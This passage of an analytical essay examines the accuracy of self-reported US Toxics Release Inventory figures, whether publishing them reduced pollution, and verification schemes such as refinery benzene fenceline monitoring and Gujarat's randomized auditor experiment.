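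These companies eventually published figures that made them look worse, which a company determined to deceive would avoid. But a correction to an old report probably gets much less attention than the original number, so a company could still benefit from understating first and correcting later. Changes in measurement methods, the usual excuse for a revision, don't seem to explain which figures companies revised.

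Berg and colleagues (2024, as reported in *Corporate Omissions*, 2026) found that companies that hired an outside firm to check their carbon figures reported significantly higher emissions than companies that didn't. Unchecked figures may therefore be too low, but investors may also be more likely to press companies with high emissions to hire a checker.

Underreporting is hard to identify in the inventory itself, because a lower reported release might be a real improvement. *Citizen Monitoring and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, a draft paper by Nguyen (2025), compared facilities with at least one PurpleAir sensor within five miles to facilities with none within ten. These sensors are cheap devices that residents install to measure fine particles in the air. Over the three years after a sensor arrived, reported fugitive emissions fell by 6.4% relative to the comparison group, or about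 365 pounds at the average facility.

Residents may be more likely to buy sensors where the air is already bad. Nguyen therefore also looked at sensors that people installed because of wildfire smoke, which is unrelated to the local factory, and again found that emissions fell. State agencies and EPA inspected more often near the sensors, which gives facilities a reason to repair leaks.

The reductions were larger at facilities that used less sophisticated methods to estimate their emissions. Nguyen takes this to mean that outside monitoring works best where a company's own oversight is weak. It could equally mean that a plant can lower its estimate more easily when the estimate is rough. The sensor data can't show which explanation is right, because the sensors count particles and can't identify a solvent vapor. But if plants had been hiding emissions and now feared exposure, one might expect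 them to report more, so the result is at least some evidence against widespread concealment.

In *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing*, Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma (2021) studied companies that activist investors had pressed to clean up. The companies' plants reported lower toxic releases, air quality within a mile of the plants improved, and the companies spent more on new pollution controls. They conclude that biased reporting doesn't explain the reductions, and the air measurements make this much more believable than the companies' reports alone would. So pressure doesn't always lead companies to understate their releases, even when it gives them a reason to.

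The digit test that de Marchi and Hamilton applied to reported lead and nitric acid emissions does little to show whether the errors were deliberate, because rough rounding can produce the same unusual digit patterns as making up numbers.

### What a company gains and risks

*Strategic Environmental Deception* (2026) models a company that chooses the wording of its environmental disclosures by weighing short-term gains in the stock market against the expected cost to its reputation and from regulators. The same reasoning applies to a number on Form R. A company that cares only about money would understate its release if:

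gain from the lower figure > chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught

Most facilities gain close to nothing by underreporting. The inventory sets no limits on releases, and few people look up a plant with moderate releases, so its manager has little reason to cheat or to spend money on getting the figure right. A plant has much more to gain if it is near the top of a ranking, or if its chemical has just turned out to be more dangerous than people thought. A lower figure may then mean fewer angry neighbors, less press coverage and perhaps fewer lawsuits.

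The chance of a penalty is very small. More than 21,000 facilities filed reports in 2020, and The Intercept counted only five EPA enforcement actions over the inventory that year, or about one for every 4,200 facilities. The pandemic may have reduced enforcement in 2020, but former regulators cited by ProPublica also described penalties for wrong figures as rare.

The fines aren't large either. The eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, lists a maximum civil penalty of $71,545 per violation, up from an original $25,000. Actual penalties tend to be far lower. Lion Technology's *EPA Enforcement Roundup* describes a settlement with a Connecticut waste treatment plant that failed to file six reports on time. The EPA Environmental Appeals Board's *In re Steeltech, Limited* (1999) concerns the company's appeal of a penalty for nine reporting violations. The third case in the table,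 from EPA's *EPCRA Enforcement Results*, is a 2001 settlement with the chemical manufacturer Catalytica Bay View. It is the only one of the three in which EPA clearly challenged the quality of the figures.

| Company | Violations | Penalty | Average per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut waste plant | 6 late reports | $30,688 | $5,115 |
| Steeltech | 9 reporting violations | $61,736 | $6,860 |
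| Catalytica Bay View | 9 inaccurate or incomplete reports, 1 late report, 8 failures to keep full records | $71,673 | $3,982 |

Multiplying the maximum penalty by a chance of one in 4,200 gives an expected cost of $17 a year. A facility with a false figure presumably runs a higher risk than average, but even if its risk were 100 times higher, the expected cost would be about $1,700. That is roughly what a company might pay an engineer for the 22 to 36 hours that EPA says a form takes. Damage to the company's reputation could cost far more than the fine, but only if someone discovered the false figure.

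This calculation suggests that companies would usually gain by cheating, but it doesn't show that most of them cheat. Many managers won't sign a false statement whatever the odds. Some facilities also overestimate their releases, because EPA can fine them for reporting too little. Zahran and colleagues found that lead reports improved, and this happened while audits and expected penalties were apparently falling, the opposite of what the formula predicts. Carelessness probably causes more bad figures than fraud does, and the plants that deliberately choose the lower estimate are probably concentrated in the minority where the figure matters.

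The law treats deliberate falsehood more severely than honest error. Under EPA's *Enforcement Response Policy for Section 313* (2017), responses to a violation range from no action, through notices and civil penalties, to criminal prosecution for making false statements to the government. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company knew its figure was false, but a civil case doesn't require proof of intent. So even if EPA wins a civil case, the public doesn't learn whether the company lied or made a mistake.

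Proving intent would be especially hard under a standard as loose as "reasonable estimates". In the Catalytica case, which EPA called one of the first of its kind in the region that includes California, almost half the counts were for missing or incomplete records. But even complete records might not show a motive. If the paint factory's manager chose the mass balance because it gave the lower answer, the worksheet would look the same as if the manager had thought it more accurate. Unless someone had written down the real reason, EPA would have no evidence of intent to show a court.

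## Did publication make firms release less?

Reported releases fell 46% from 1988 to 1999, according to EPA. Brookings' *Is Sunshine the Best Disinfectant?* notes that the usual explanation was disclosure rather than new federal rules and penalties. By 1997 EPA was describing the inventory as one of the most effective environmental requirements ever. Part of the decline did not reflect real reductions, and it is hard to tell how much of the rest companies would have achieved without the inventory.

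### No earlier data and no comparison group

Bui (2005) points out in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* that there is no direct way to test how companies responded to publication, because nobody tracked toxic emissions nationally before 1987. The trend after publication therefore can't be compared with national data from before it.

The estimated effect of publication depends heavily on how releases would have changed without it. Reported releases fell by 37% from 1988 to 1993. If they would otherwise have fallen by 5% a year, or 23% over the five years, publication left them 19% lower than they would have been. If they would otherwise have risen by 2% a year, publication left them 43% lower. The inventory's data are equally consistent with both assumptions.

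Another common test, comparing companies that a law covers with companies it doesn't, is hard to apply here because the inventory covered all the larger manufacturers at once and exempt companies file no reports.

Other things also changed in the same years. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required new controls on toxic air emissions, which made up more than half of manufacturers' releases. In 1991 EPA started the 33/50 program, in which companies volunteered to cut their releases of 17 chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The program measured these cuts from 1988, so it counted more than two years of reductions made before it began. A recession also began in 1990, and manufacturing then boomed for the rest of the decade. Graham and Miller report that EPA officials gave the boom as one reason the decline in releases slowed.

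The Clean Air Act can't easily explain all of the early decline in releases, because EPA issued its first big rule for organic chemical plants only in 1994. But companies knew the rules were coming, and the Act let plants delay compliance for six years if they made an early 90% cut in their toxic emissions.

These causes also overlap with publication. Supporters of the 1990 amendments cited the inventory's first totals, and the 33/50 program relied on the inventory to measure progress. If publication helped bring about a rule that cut emissions, it deserves some of the credit, but a study that subtracts the effect of the rules would leave that contribution out.

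Researchers have mostly compared companies that should have felt the publicity strongly with companies that should have felt it less. This can show whether publicity mattered for some companies, but it would miss any effect they all felt equally.

### Investors

Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, looked at share prices on the day in June 1989 when EPA first released the data. This kind of study, called an event study, estimates how much a share would normally have moved that day given the movement of the whole market, and treats the difference as the effect of the news:

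abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

A share's abnormal return is its actual return minus the return expected from how it has usually moved with the market. If a share would normally have fallen by 0.5% but fell by 0.8%, its abnormal return is −0.3%. Hamilton found that companies in the inventory had negative abnormal returns, which cost shareholders an average of $4.1 million per company.

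This effect is small, 0.27% for a company worth $1.5 billion, and a share price can easily move 1.5% in a day for unrelated reasons. To detect the drop, a researcher has to average over many companies and hope that their unrelated movements cancel out. But EPA released everyone's figures on the same day, so any other news affecting chemical or oil companies would have moved many of the shares together. Bui noticed that earlier studies hadn't allowed for this.

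If the daily noise in each share is σ, and ρ is the correlation between any two companies' abnormal returns, the standard error of the average over n companies is:

(σ / √n) × √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 400 companies and σ = 1.5%, the standard error is 0.075% if ρ is zero, so a drop of 0.27% is 3.6 standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. If ρ is only 0.02, the standard error triples to about 0.22%. The same drop is then 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance.

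When Bui corrected for the shared date, the abnormal returns of petroleum companies were not significant. This makes Hamilton's result for 1989 less certain but doesn't overturn it for industry as a whole, because a test on one industry has fewer companies and could easily miss a small drop. Investors also seem to react differently to different industries, as *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (Connors, Johnston and Gao, 2013) found by comparing three highly polluting ones.

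In *Information as Regulation*, Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most on the day the data were published later reduced their emissions more than others in their industries.

This is the best evidence for the investor explanation, but the companies whose shares fell most may have been the worst polluters. If so, they probably had the most cheap reductions available and faced the most pressure from regulators and neighbors. The cuts are also self-reported, and a company embarrassed by a high figure has a reason to recalculate it as well as a reason to reduce its releases.

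*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* objects that the price drops were "very short-lived" and so gave companies little reason to buy expensive equipment. But it cites a study of how much manufacturers pollute, not of share prices. A share can lose 0.27% in one day and never regain it, leaving its owners permanently poorer, so the objection needs evidence that the prices recovered.

Mark Cohen, who co-wrote the 1997 study, raised a better objection in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (2001). Investors may care about pollution only because they expect fines, cleanup bills or spending on new equipment. Several studies of other bad environmental news, such as spills and prosecutions, found that these costs explained the whole drop in share prices and that damage to reputation explained none of it. If the same was true in 1989, investors were mostly predicting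 what regulators and courts would do.

### Managers

Before the inventory, a company could report its pollution to the government for years without learning the total. Water permits might measure how much oxygen the waste would use up in a river, while air permits lumped many different vapors together in pounds, so nobody could add up the releases of a single chemical. In a chapter of her book on disclosure, which Brookings (2016) published online, Mary Graham writes that most of this information made "a one-way trip to Washington or state capitals".

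Form R made companies add up their releases, which could help them find ways to save money. The invented plant from earlier buys 50,000 pounds of cleaning solvent a year and lets 45,000 pounds evaporate. If the solvent costs 60 cents a pound, the plant loses $27,000 a year, but its accounts might show only a routine purchase of cleaning supplies. Once an engineer has written 45,000 on a form, someone may ask whether a condenser would pay for itself. A $40,000 condenser that recovers half of the lost solvent would do so in about three years.

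The chemical company Monsanto is the standard example. In 1988, as the first reports were coming due, its chief executive, Richard Mahoney, pledged to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90% by the end of 1992. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, which is otherwise skeptical of the inventory, accepts that such cases occurred and describes gathering the data inside the company as a major motive. It quotes Graham's explanation that "the numbers had never been added up before".

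EPA didn't release the data until June 1989, so neither investors nor newspapers could have been reacting to EPA's figures when Mahoney made his pledge. Either the total itself shocked Monsanto's management, or they expected it to shock everyone else. If the total alone was enough, a law requiring companies to compile their figures but not publish them would have worked just as well, whereas publication was essential if managers were afraid of the headlines. Monsanto announced its target publicly, which suggests it had its reputation in mind, but one company's decision can't settle the question. The pledge also covered only air emissions, so Monsanto could have met it partly by sending waste elsewhere.

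Compiling the figures can surprise managers only once. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* observes that the success stories all come from right after the law passed, as one would expect if companies found their easiest savings in the first few years. EPA officials offered a similar explanation for the slowdown after 1993, saying that companies had made the quick and inexpensive changes first. But almost any cause would produce this pattern, because companies under any kind of pressure usually start with the cheapest reductions.

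Publication lets companies compare themselves with one another, which private accounting can't do. Cohen says that many corporate environmental managers told him they closely watched their competitors' figures to see how they ranked. He compares this to a fee on emissions, since a company will keep cutting as long as a better ranking is worth more to it than the cuts cost. But nobody sets the size of this incentive as they would a fee, and it has no effect on a company that doesn't care about its rank. A company can also improve its rank without polluting less, for instance by turning a dirty subsidiary into an outside supplier.

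### Neighbors and the press

Hamilton also studied newspaper coverage of the 1989 data release. Print journalists were more likely to write about companies that reported higher air emissions or larger shipments of toxic waste. This shows that reporters used the data, but not that their stories reduced pollution. In a later book cited in *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, Hamilton described how communities focused on how many pounds of chemicals a company released instead of how toxic they were, which brought bad publicity to some companies whose releases were relatively minor.

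Michael Kraft, Troy Abel and Mark Stephan looked for the effect of local pressure in a paper for EPA's 2004 workshop. Using data on 11,353 facilities, they calculated each state's ratio of facilities that reduced their releases between 1991 and 1997 to those that increased them. The best predictor of a high ratio was the share of the state's residents who belonged to conservation groups. States with less polarized politics also had higher ratios. The same factors were poor predictors of changes in the total waste that facilities produced.

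This fits the idea that organized neighbors push factories to clean up. But the comparison covers only 50 states, and states with many conservationists probably differ in other relevant ways, such as stricter regulators or fewer old smelters. The paper also mentions a survey in which over half of corporate leaders said pressure from community activists had affected their companies' behavior, sometimes leading to less pollution. Executives should know what influenced them, but they might also want to seem responsive.

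Bui and Christopher Mayer compared repeated sales of the same houses in Massachusetts and found no significant effect of reported releases on prices at the zip code level. If neighbors used the data, prices might fall near plants that turned out to be dirty, but a zip code may be too large an area to show this, since a plant's fumes may affect only the nearest few streets.

Economists got a better test when EPA added power plants and other heavy polluters to the inventory in 1998 and published their first figures in 2000. The plants hadn't suddenly become dirtier, so any reaction in 2000 was probably to the information. Sanders used this change and concluded, contrary to the earlier findings, that households did revise their beliefs about local pollution. In their study of the same event, Moulton, Sanders and Wentland quote the environmentalist John Sheehan, who said people already knew these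 plants polluted but not how much.

Even if house prices do respond, it isn't clear that this puts pressure on the plant. Bui points out that cheaper land next door could benefit a polluter. Neighbors have more influence when they complain to someone who can order the plant to do something.

### Regulators and courts

Bui's main study linked individual oil refineries' inventory reports to confidential Census data on their inputs, output and spending on pollution control. It is one of the few studies that could test whether the reductions had another cause. Refineries became substantially cleaner after 1987, and neither a switch to unlisted chemicals nor a change in their products explained the improvement.

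Much of the improvement seems to have been a side effect of ordinary air pollution rules. These rules limit common pollutants such as sulfur dioxide and the vapors that form smog, and they are stricter in counties with dirtier air. Refineries that spent more on controlling the common pollutants had lower toxic releases, and releases also varied with how strict the local rules were. Equipment that stops gasoline vapor from escaping also stops the benzene in it, so a refinery that bought such equipment to meet a smog rule would have reported lower benzene releases even if the figures had never been published.

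But Bui also found that refineries released significantly less, relative to their size, in states that had added their own rules on toxic chemicals, especially states with specific reduction targets. Bui thinks these state rules are the most likely way the inventory cut pollution. State officials who had never known which plants released benzene, or how much, could now look it up, set a target and measure progress. By 2004 about 35 states had some kind of expanded right-to-know law. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a state that sets targets for toxic chemicals is probably strict with refineries in other ways too.

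The extra inspections that Nguyen found near residents' air sensors may have worked in a similar way.

Lawsuits can also make disclosure laws more effective. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* favors the example of Proposition 65, a 1986 California law that requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. The warnings are everywhere in the state, and consumers often ignore them. But private groups can sue companies that fail to warn, and these lawsuits have led companies to change their products and install air pollution controls. Other state and federal rules then used California's list of chemicals as a starting point.

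The inventory has produced much less litigation. A family that sues a chemical plant generally has to show that the plant's chemical reached them and made them ill, and an annual total in pounds shows neither. Such cases are also slow and expensive. A lawyer can still use the data to decide where to start looking.

### The case that publication did nothing

*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* concludes that the inventory isn't causing companies to pollute less, and that disclosure works best when it has legal consequences. It relies mainly on Volokh's account of paper changes and on studies by Khanna and colleagues (1998) and Grant and Jones (2004). Paper changes probably account for less than half of the fall in reported releases, and the two studies support the conclusion less than the article suggests.

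Khanna and her colleagues studied chemical companies over several years of releases. As Bui summarizes their results, investors reacted badly to companies that kept doing poorly, and the companies that suffered the resulting losses then cut their on-site releases. But they also shipped more waste elsewhere, and their total waste didn't fall. This is arguably disappointing, but it is evidence that publication changed what companies did, and it supports the investor mechanism that the article rejects.

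In *Do Manufacturers Pollute Less Under the Regulation-Through-Information Regime?*, Grant and Jones (2004) used data on individual plants to test whether plants released less in states that funded their own right-to-know programs. They found no net effect, which is substantial evidence against the idea that these state programs worked. But EPA published the federal figures for plants in every state, so a comparison between states with and without funded programs would find no difference even if publication made every plant in the country cut its releases by 20%. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the federal inventory reduced releases.

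Evidence from drinking water suggests that publicity can work when researchers have a proper comparison group. A 1996 law required water suppliers to give customers an annual report on contaminants and violations, and larger suppliers had to mail it to them. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003, so they had several years of data from before the law. Mailing the reports reduced total violations by 30% to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. (Bennear is the Lori Snyder who studied the inventory's thresholds.)

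These are large effects, but they may not carry over to factories. Everyone who gets a water report drinks the water, and the report lists violations of binding limits, so a customer who complains can point to a legal violation, whereas a factory's release is usually legal. The study is good evidence that publicity can work, and it fits the article's view that publicity works best alongside enforceable rules.

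Cohen, unlike the article, says the inventory "clearly caused firms to improve". He wrote the paper for Environmental Defense, which ran Scorecard, and his claim is stronger than his evidence, since he also says that nobody fully understands how the inventory had this effect. He is right that the mechanism matters, because a government that copies the inventory but leaves out whatever made it work will not get the same improvement.

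Publication probably made some companies release less, mainly in the first few years. Monsanto's pledge and the behavior of the companies whose shares fell are hard to explain otherwise, though each has weaknesses as evidence. But the evidence doesn't justify crediting publication with most of the real decline, let alone all of it. The refinery study found that ordinary regulation caused much of the decline in at least one industry, and no study has a credible estimate of what national releases would have been without the inventory. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. If the inventory worked mostly by helping regulators write and enforce rules, it reduced pollution through the legal route that the skeptics favor.

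### Turning pounds into risk

Most people can't tell from a figure like "500 pounds of ethylene oxide" how much danger they are in. Suppose one plant releases 100,000 pounds of a mild carcinogen and another releases 500 pounds of a gas that is 1,000 times as potent. Other things being equal, the second plant is five times as dangerous, though it would rank far lower on a list by weight.

Outside groups have done much of the work of making the inventory's data understandable. Environmental Defense's website Scorecard let users sort the data in 40 ways, including by a risk score that combined toxicity with exposure. Bill Pease, the toxicologist who created it, got the idea because so many people asked him to explain the government's figures. Scorecard alarmed the chemical industry's trade association in 1998, which shows that the industry felt pressure, but not that companies then cut their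 releases.

The Toxic 100 was a list meant to shame the country's largest toxic polluters by name. It ranked whole corporations, so a company couldn't avoid notice by spreading its releases over many small plants. ProPublica's map went further by showing the estimated cancer risk from industrial air pollution street by street.

*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* cites a 2010 study by Hyunhoe Bae, Peter Wilcoxen and David Popp, which found that the inventory reduced health risks most in states that analyzed the data and passed it on to the public. This seems to conflict with Grant and Jones, who found that funded state programs made no difference. Both could be right if the states' analysis led companies to cut their most dangerous chemicals first, which would lower the risk without much change in the pounds released. But states that analyze their data well may also be better at regulating,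 which could explain the 2010 result, as it could in other comparisons between states.

Risk estimates can also mislead. They multiply the reported release by estimates of how toxic the chemical is, how it spreads and how many people breathe it, so any error in the reported release causes a proportional error in the risk estimate, as happened with Boeing's chromium.

*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* reports that Environmental Defense and most of the other organizations that repackaged the inventory have since stopped doing so. This isn't surprising, since the work is expensive and has to be redone every year.

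Many of them depended on EPA for the hardest part of the calculation. Darya Minovi, a researcher at the Union of Concerned Scientists, used EPA's cancer risk estimates to map plants that sterilize medical equipment with ethylene oxide. Mulkey reports that the 2023 map showed more than 14 million people living within five miles of a facility that emitted the gas. It highlighted 23 sterilizing plants that EPA had found raised the local cancer risk. Campaigners used the map to press for tighter limits, which EPA adopted in 2024. The map was only one of many pressures on EPA, but it shows how published data can help produce a binding rule.

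That map would be much harder to make now. In April 2026, a year late, EPA released its air toxics data for 2021 without cancer risk estimates, for the first time in nearly 25 years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Cancer Risk Is Still There, Even If the Data Isn't* (2026) says EPA gave no public explanation. The air toxics data was the main official source of neighborhood estimates that covered traffic and other sources as well as factories. It is separate from the Toxics Release Inventory, which EPA still publishes.

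EPA still provides the concentrations, so in principle anyone can work out the risk. For each place, the calculation is:

cancer risk = (C₁ × U₁) + (C₂ × U₂) + …

where C is the concentration of each chemical and U is the estimated risk from breathing one unit of it for a lifetime. The arithmetic is easy, but the files cover nearly 200 pollutants at more than 8 million locations, which could mean well over a billion concentrations. EPA also used to provide an interactive map and plain-language explanations, and this release has neither. A university research group could rebuild the estimates in a few weeks, but a parent who wants to know about the air around one school probably couldn't.

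## Which checks have made self-reported pollution data more accurate?

EPA's routine checks mostly compare reported figures with one another, but a few governments have gone further. Oregon's engineers review the calculations behind companies' figures, and Massachusetts makes companies report how much of each chemical they use. US oil refineries have to measure benzene at their boundaries. The Indian state of Gujarat tried a new way of hiring the auditors who inspect its factories. Only the Gujarat reform had a randomly chosen comparison group, so the evidence for it is much stronger than for the other three.

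### Oregon's review of calculations

Oregon runs its own inventory of toxic air emissions. Facilities must send the state the detailed calculations behind their figures, and state engineers check them. J.R. Giska, an air-quality engineer at Oregon's environmental agency, told ProPublica that the agency reviews company data "at a level that the TRI reporting does not even come close to". The agency doesn't usually consult the federal inventory because it has found discrepancies there. Residents helped bring about the state program. Mary Peveto, who founded a Portland clean-air group, thought pressing Oregon for a new database would be more useful than trying to get EPA to improve the federal one.

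An engineer who has the worksheet can redo the calculation, notice a missing vent, or ask why the facility used an emission factor when it had a stack test. If the invented paint factory reported 1,500 pounds, a reviewer would see how uncertain the mass balance was and could ask for a test of the main vent. But like EPA's early site surveys, the review could easily miss that a published emission factor is too low for a whole industry.

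The best evidence for Oregon's approach is the Boeing case, in which the state's files showed that the federal chromium figure was far too high. However, Oregon's review did not correct the federal figure, and one case and an agency's account of its own work can't show how accurate Oregon's data are overall.

Reviewing forms mainly takes engineers' time. If each review took two hours, checking all of the roughly 80,000 forms EPA receives each year would take 160,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 80 people.

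### Massachusetts's reports on chemical use

In Massachusetts, companies report how much of a listed chemical they used, how much left in their products, and how much became waste. They also have to draw up plans for using less, and a state-certified specialist has to sign off on each plan.

These extra figures allow a cross-check that Form R doesn't. The paint factory would have to report that it used 50,000 pounds of solvent and shipped 46,000 pounds in paint, which leaves 4,000 pounds. If it reported sending 2,500 pounds to a waste contractor and releasing only 300 pounds to the air, a neighbor could see that 1,200 pounds were missing. The check would also catch a company that reported everything it bought as a release, as Boeing did, if the company also had to report how much of the chemical stayed on its products.

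But all the numbers come from the same company's records. A factory that wanted to hide the 1,200 pounds could add them to its product figure, which would rise by only 2.6%. The certified planner might notice, since planning properly requires knowing where the chemical goes. However, the planner is the company's employee or consultant, and the plan is meant to reduce use of the chemical rather than check the release.

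Nobody seems to have compared Massachusetts's figures with independent measurements, so it isn't clear how much the cross-check improves accuracy. The state's data have been more useful for interpreting reported reductions, as in Snyder's study of the reporting thresholds.

### Benzene at the refinery fence

Refineries' benzene emissions are hard to check from records because most escape from tanks, leaks and other open sources rather than through a stack. EPA estimates that share at 85%, according to EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Should Enhance Oversight to Ensure that All Refineries Comply* (2023). In 2015 EPA therefore issued a rule requiring refineries to place air samplers around their perimeters. The first results date from January 2018.

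Each sampler collects benzene for two weeks. The refinery subtracts the lowest reading from the highest, to remove benzene that drifted in from elsewhere, and averages the differences over the latest 26 periods, or one year:

refinery's benzene level = average of (highest reading − lowest reading)

If this level is above 9 micrograms per cubic meter, the refinery has to look for the cause and take initial steps to fix it within 45 days. If the next reading is still too high, or the repairs will take longer, it has to submit a plan with a schedule. Failing to investigate or make appropriate repairs is a violation, but exceeding 9 isn't. Refineries send all their readings to EPA, which publishes them.

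EPA based the level of 9 on the emissions that refineries had reported, not on health effects. It modeled the benzene concentrations at their fences, assuming that they followed all the rules on benzene, and found that none should exceed 9. But by September 2021, 25 of 118 refineries had measured more than that at least once. Unless the model was wrong or the benzene came from a neighbor, these refineries were emitting more than they had reported or breaking a pollution rule. The monitors therefore provide a rough test of the reported figures, although the rule doesn't require refineries to correct Form R, and concentrations at a fence don't convert easily into pounds per year.

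Environmental Defense Fund's *Benzene Pollution from Oil Refineries Decreased Nationally in Recent Years* reports that the average benzene level has fallen by 50% since monitoring began. According to Environmental Integrity Project's *Cancer-Causing Benzene Pollution from U.S. Refineries Down Significantly*, the number of refineries above the action level at year-end fell from 12 in 2020 to 11 in 2021, nine in 2022 and six in 2023. The level at the Krotz Springs refinery in Louisiana fell from 31 micrograms to 6 over those three years.

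Benzene levels rose at some refineries. The annual average at Marathon's Galveston Bay refinery in Texas went from 8.6 in 2018 to 19.8 in 2021, according to Environmental Integrity Project's *Nearly Half of U.S. Refineries Releasing Benzene*. Levels in Texas and Louisiana were more than five times those in California and Washington, and Environmental Defense Fund found that refinery size didn't explain the difference well.

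It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the monitoring. The rule covers refineries nationwide, so there is no obvious comparison group, and there are no national readings from before it took effect. Refineries that repaired leaks between 2015 and 2018 would have started with lower readings, so the data may understate the improvement. On the other hand, some of the fall may have come from refineries closing or producing less during the pandemic. But a closed refinery can still emit benzene. Philadelphia Energy Solutions stopped refining in July 2019 after an explosion, so an estimate based on its output would have been zero. Yet its readings were above 9 in 57% of the two-week periods over the next two years, probably because tanks on the site still held benzene.

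The measurements also have weaknesses. A refinery can ask EPA to let it subtract benzene from other sources, such as a chemical plant next door, but the rule requires it to use extra monitors to determine how much to subtract. The Inspector General's staff examined five of the 13 approved plans, all for Valero refineries, and found that every one used only a model. In one two-week period, Valero's Corpus Christi East refinery measured 385 micrograms and reported 3. The model may have been right, but nobody could tell from the measurements. In September 2025, EPA's *Enforcement Alert* (2025) stated that the rule doesn't allow refineries to use models for this purpose.

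Five refineries also failed to submit data for at least one period, and one of them missed 13, or half a year's worth. Others reported high levels but faced little pressure to lower them. Of the nine refineries that the auditors ranked worst, only one had been subject to enforcement action by September 2021. That refinery, in Artesia, New Mexico, had identified a leaking tank as the main cause and taken it out of service, but then started using it again. Its highest two-week result was 998 micrograms. EPA sent a notice of violation in May 2020 and didn't conclude the case until spring 2025, assuming this is the refinery described in the 2025 alert, which gives matching facts but no name.

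### The Gujarat audits

Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, has required outside audits of its most polluting factories since 1996. An auditor visits the plant in three seasons of the year, takes pollution readings, and submits a report to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and certification, couldn't audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing false reports. Although these rules were strict on paper, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

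Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. For two years, 2009 and 2010, the new system worked as follows:

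- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to do the work properly. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

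To score accuracy, the researchers calculated for each pollutant:

(auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

The researchers averaged the results for water pollutants and air pollutants separately, then averaged the two figures. Dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings vary, put different pollutants on the same scale. A score of zero meant the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings on average, and a negative score meant the auditor's readings were too low.

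Near the end of the second year, the college staff also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without having told the auditors that this might happen. The results for particles in the smoke from boilers, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic meter, were damning:

| Share of readings at plants under the old system | Auditors | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |
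| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |

Auditors seem to have invented many of these readings. A report just under the limit shows that a plant complies and is less likely to attract attention than a very low one. The price of an audit, 24,000 rupees, was well below the estimated cost of taking and analyzing the samples, which also suggests that some auditors skipped the measurements. Before the experiment, plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees.

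Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 81%, to about 5%. It also narrowed the average gap between the auditors' readings and the repeat readings by nearly 70%. Some false reporting remained. For particles, 39% of the auditors' readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

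Some firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a pollutant was within the limit when it worked under the new one. More honest auditors joining the new system therefore can't be the whole explanation. These firms evidently knew how to take an accurate reading, and often didn't do so when the plant was the customer.

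Plants under the new system also polluted less. In a separate survey of both groups about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mainly because their water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The effect on air pollution was small and not statistically significant. The overall figure depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine, but the effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on auditors.

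The reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator rarely closed a plant that was slightly over the limit. But when a reading was over ten times the limit, it ordered a closure or cut off the utilities, or threatened to, in more than 70% of cases, so those plants had much more to fear from an honest audit. If the regulator had never punished anyone, accurate reports might have had little effect on pollution.

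The old system failed because an auditor who reported the truth risked losing the customer. Plants could shop around for a lenient report, and auditors who expected to write one anyway could save money by not taking samples. The regulator knew the reports were unreliable and mostly ignored them, which made auditors even less likely to be caught. An outside audit can therefore add almost no information when the audited company chooses its auditor, even if the auditor is qualified and false reports carry heavy penalties.

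The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because every plant in the new group got every part. Some evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began and didn't jump at the other plants, though something else could have changed at the same time. The results might have faded after two years, for instance if plants had started bribing the people who took the repeat readings.

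### Gaming the monitors

Measurements can mislead if the plant knows when they will happen. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could run its pollution controls properly just for the day of the visit.

American cities also seem to pollute less when they know they are being monitored. Under the Clean Air Act, some air monitors run only once every six days, on a predictable schedule. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data and found significantly worse air on the other five days. The difference came from a brief drop in pollution on monitored days, especially when a city was at risk of breaking federal limits. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on those days, which suggests that local officials were involved. The official record therefore understated the pollution that residents breathed.

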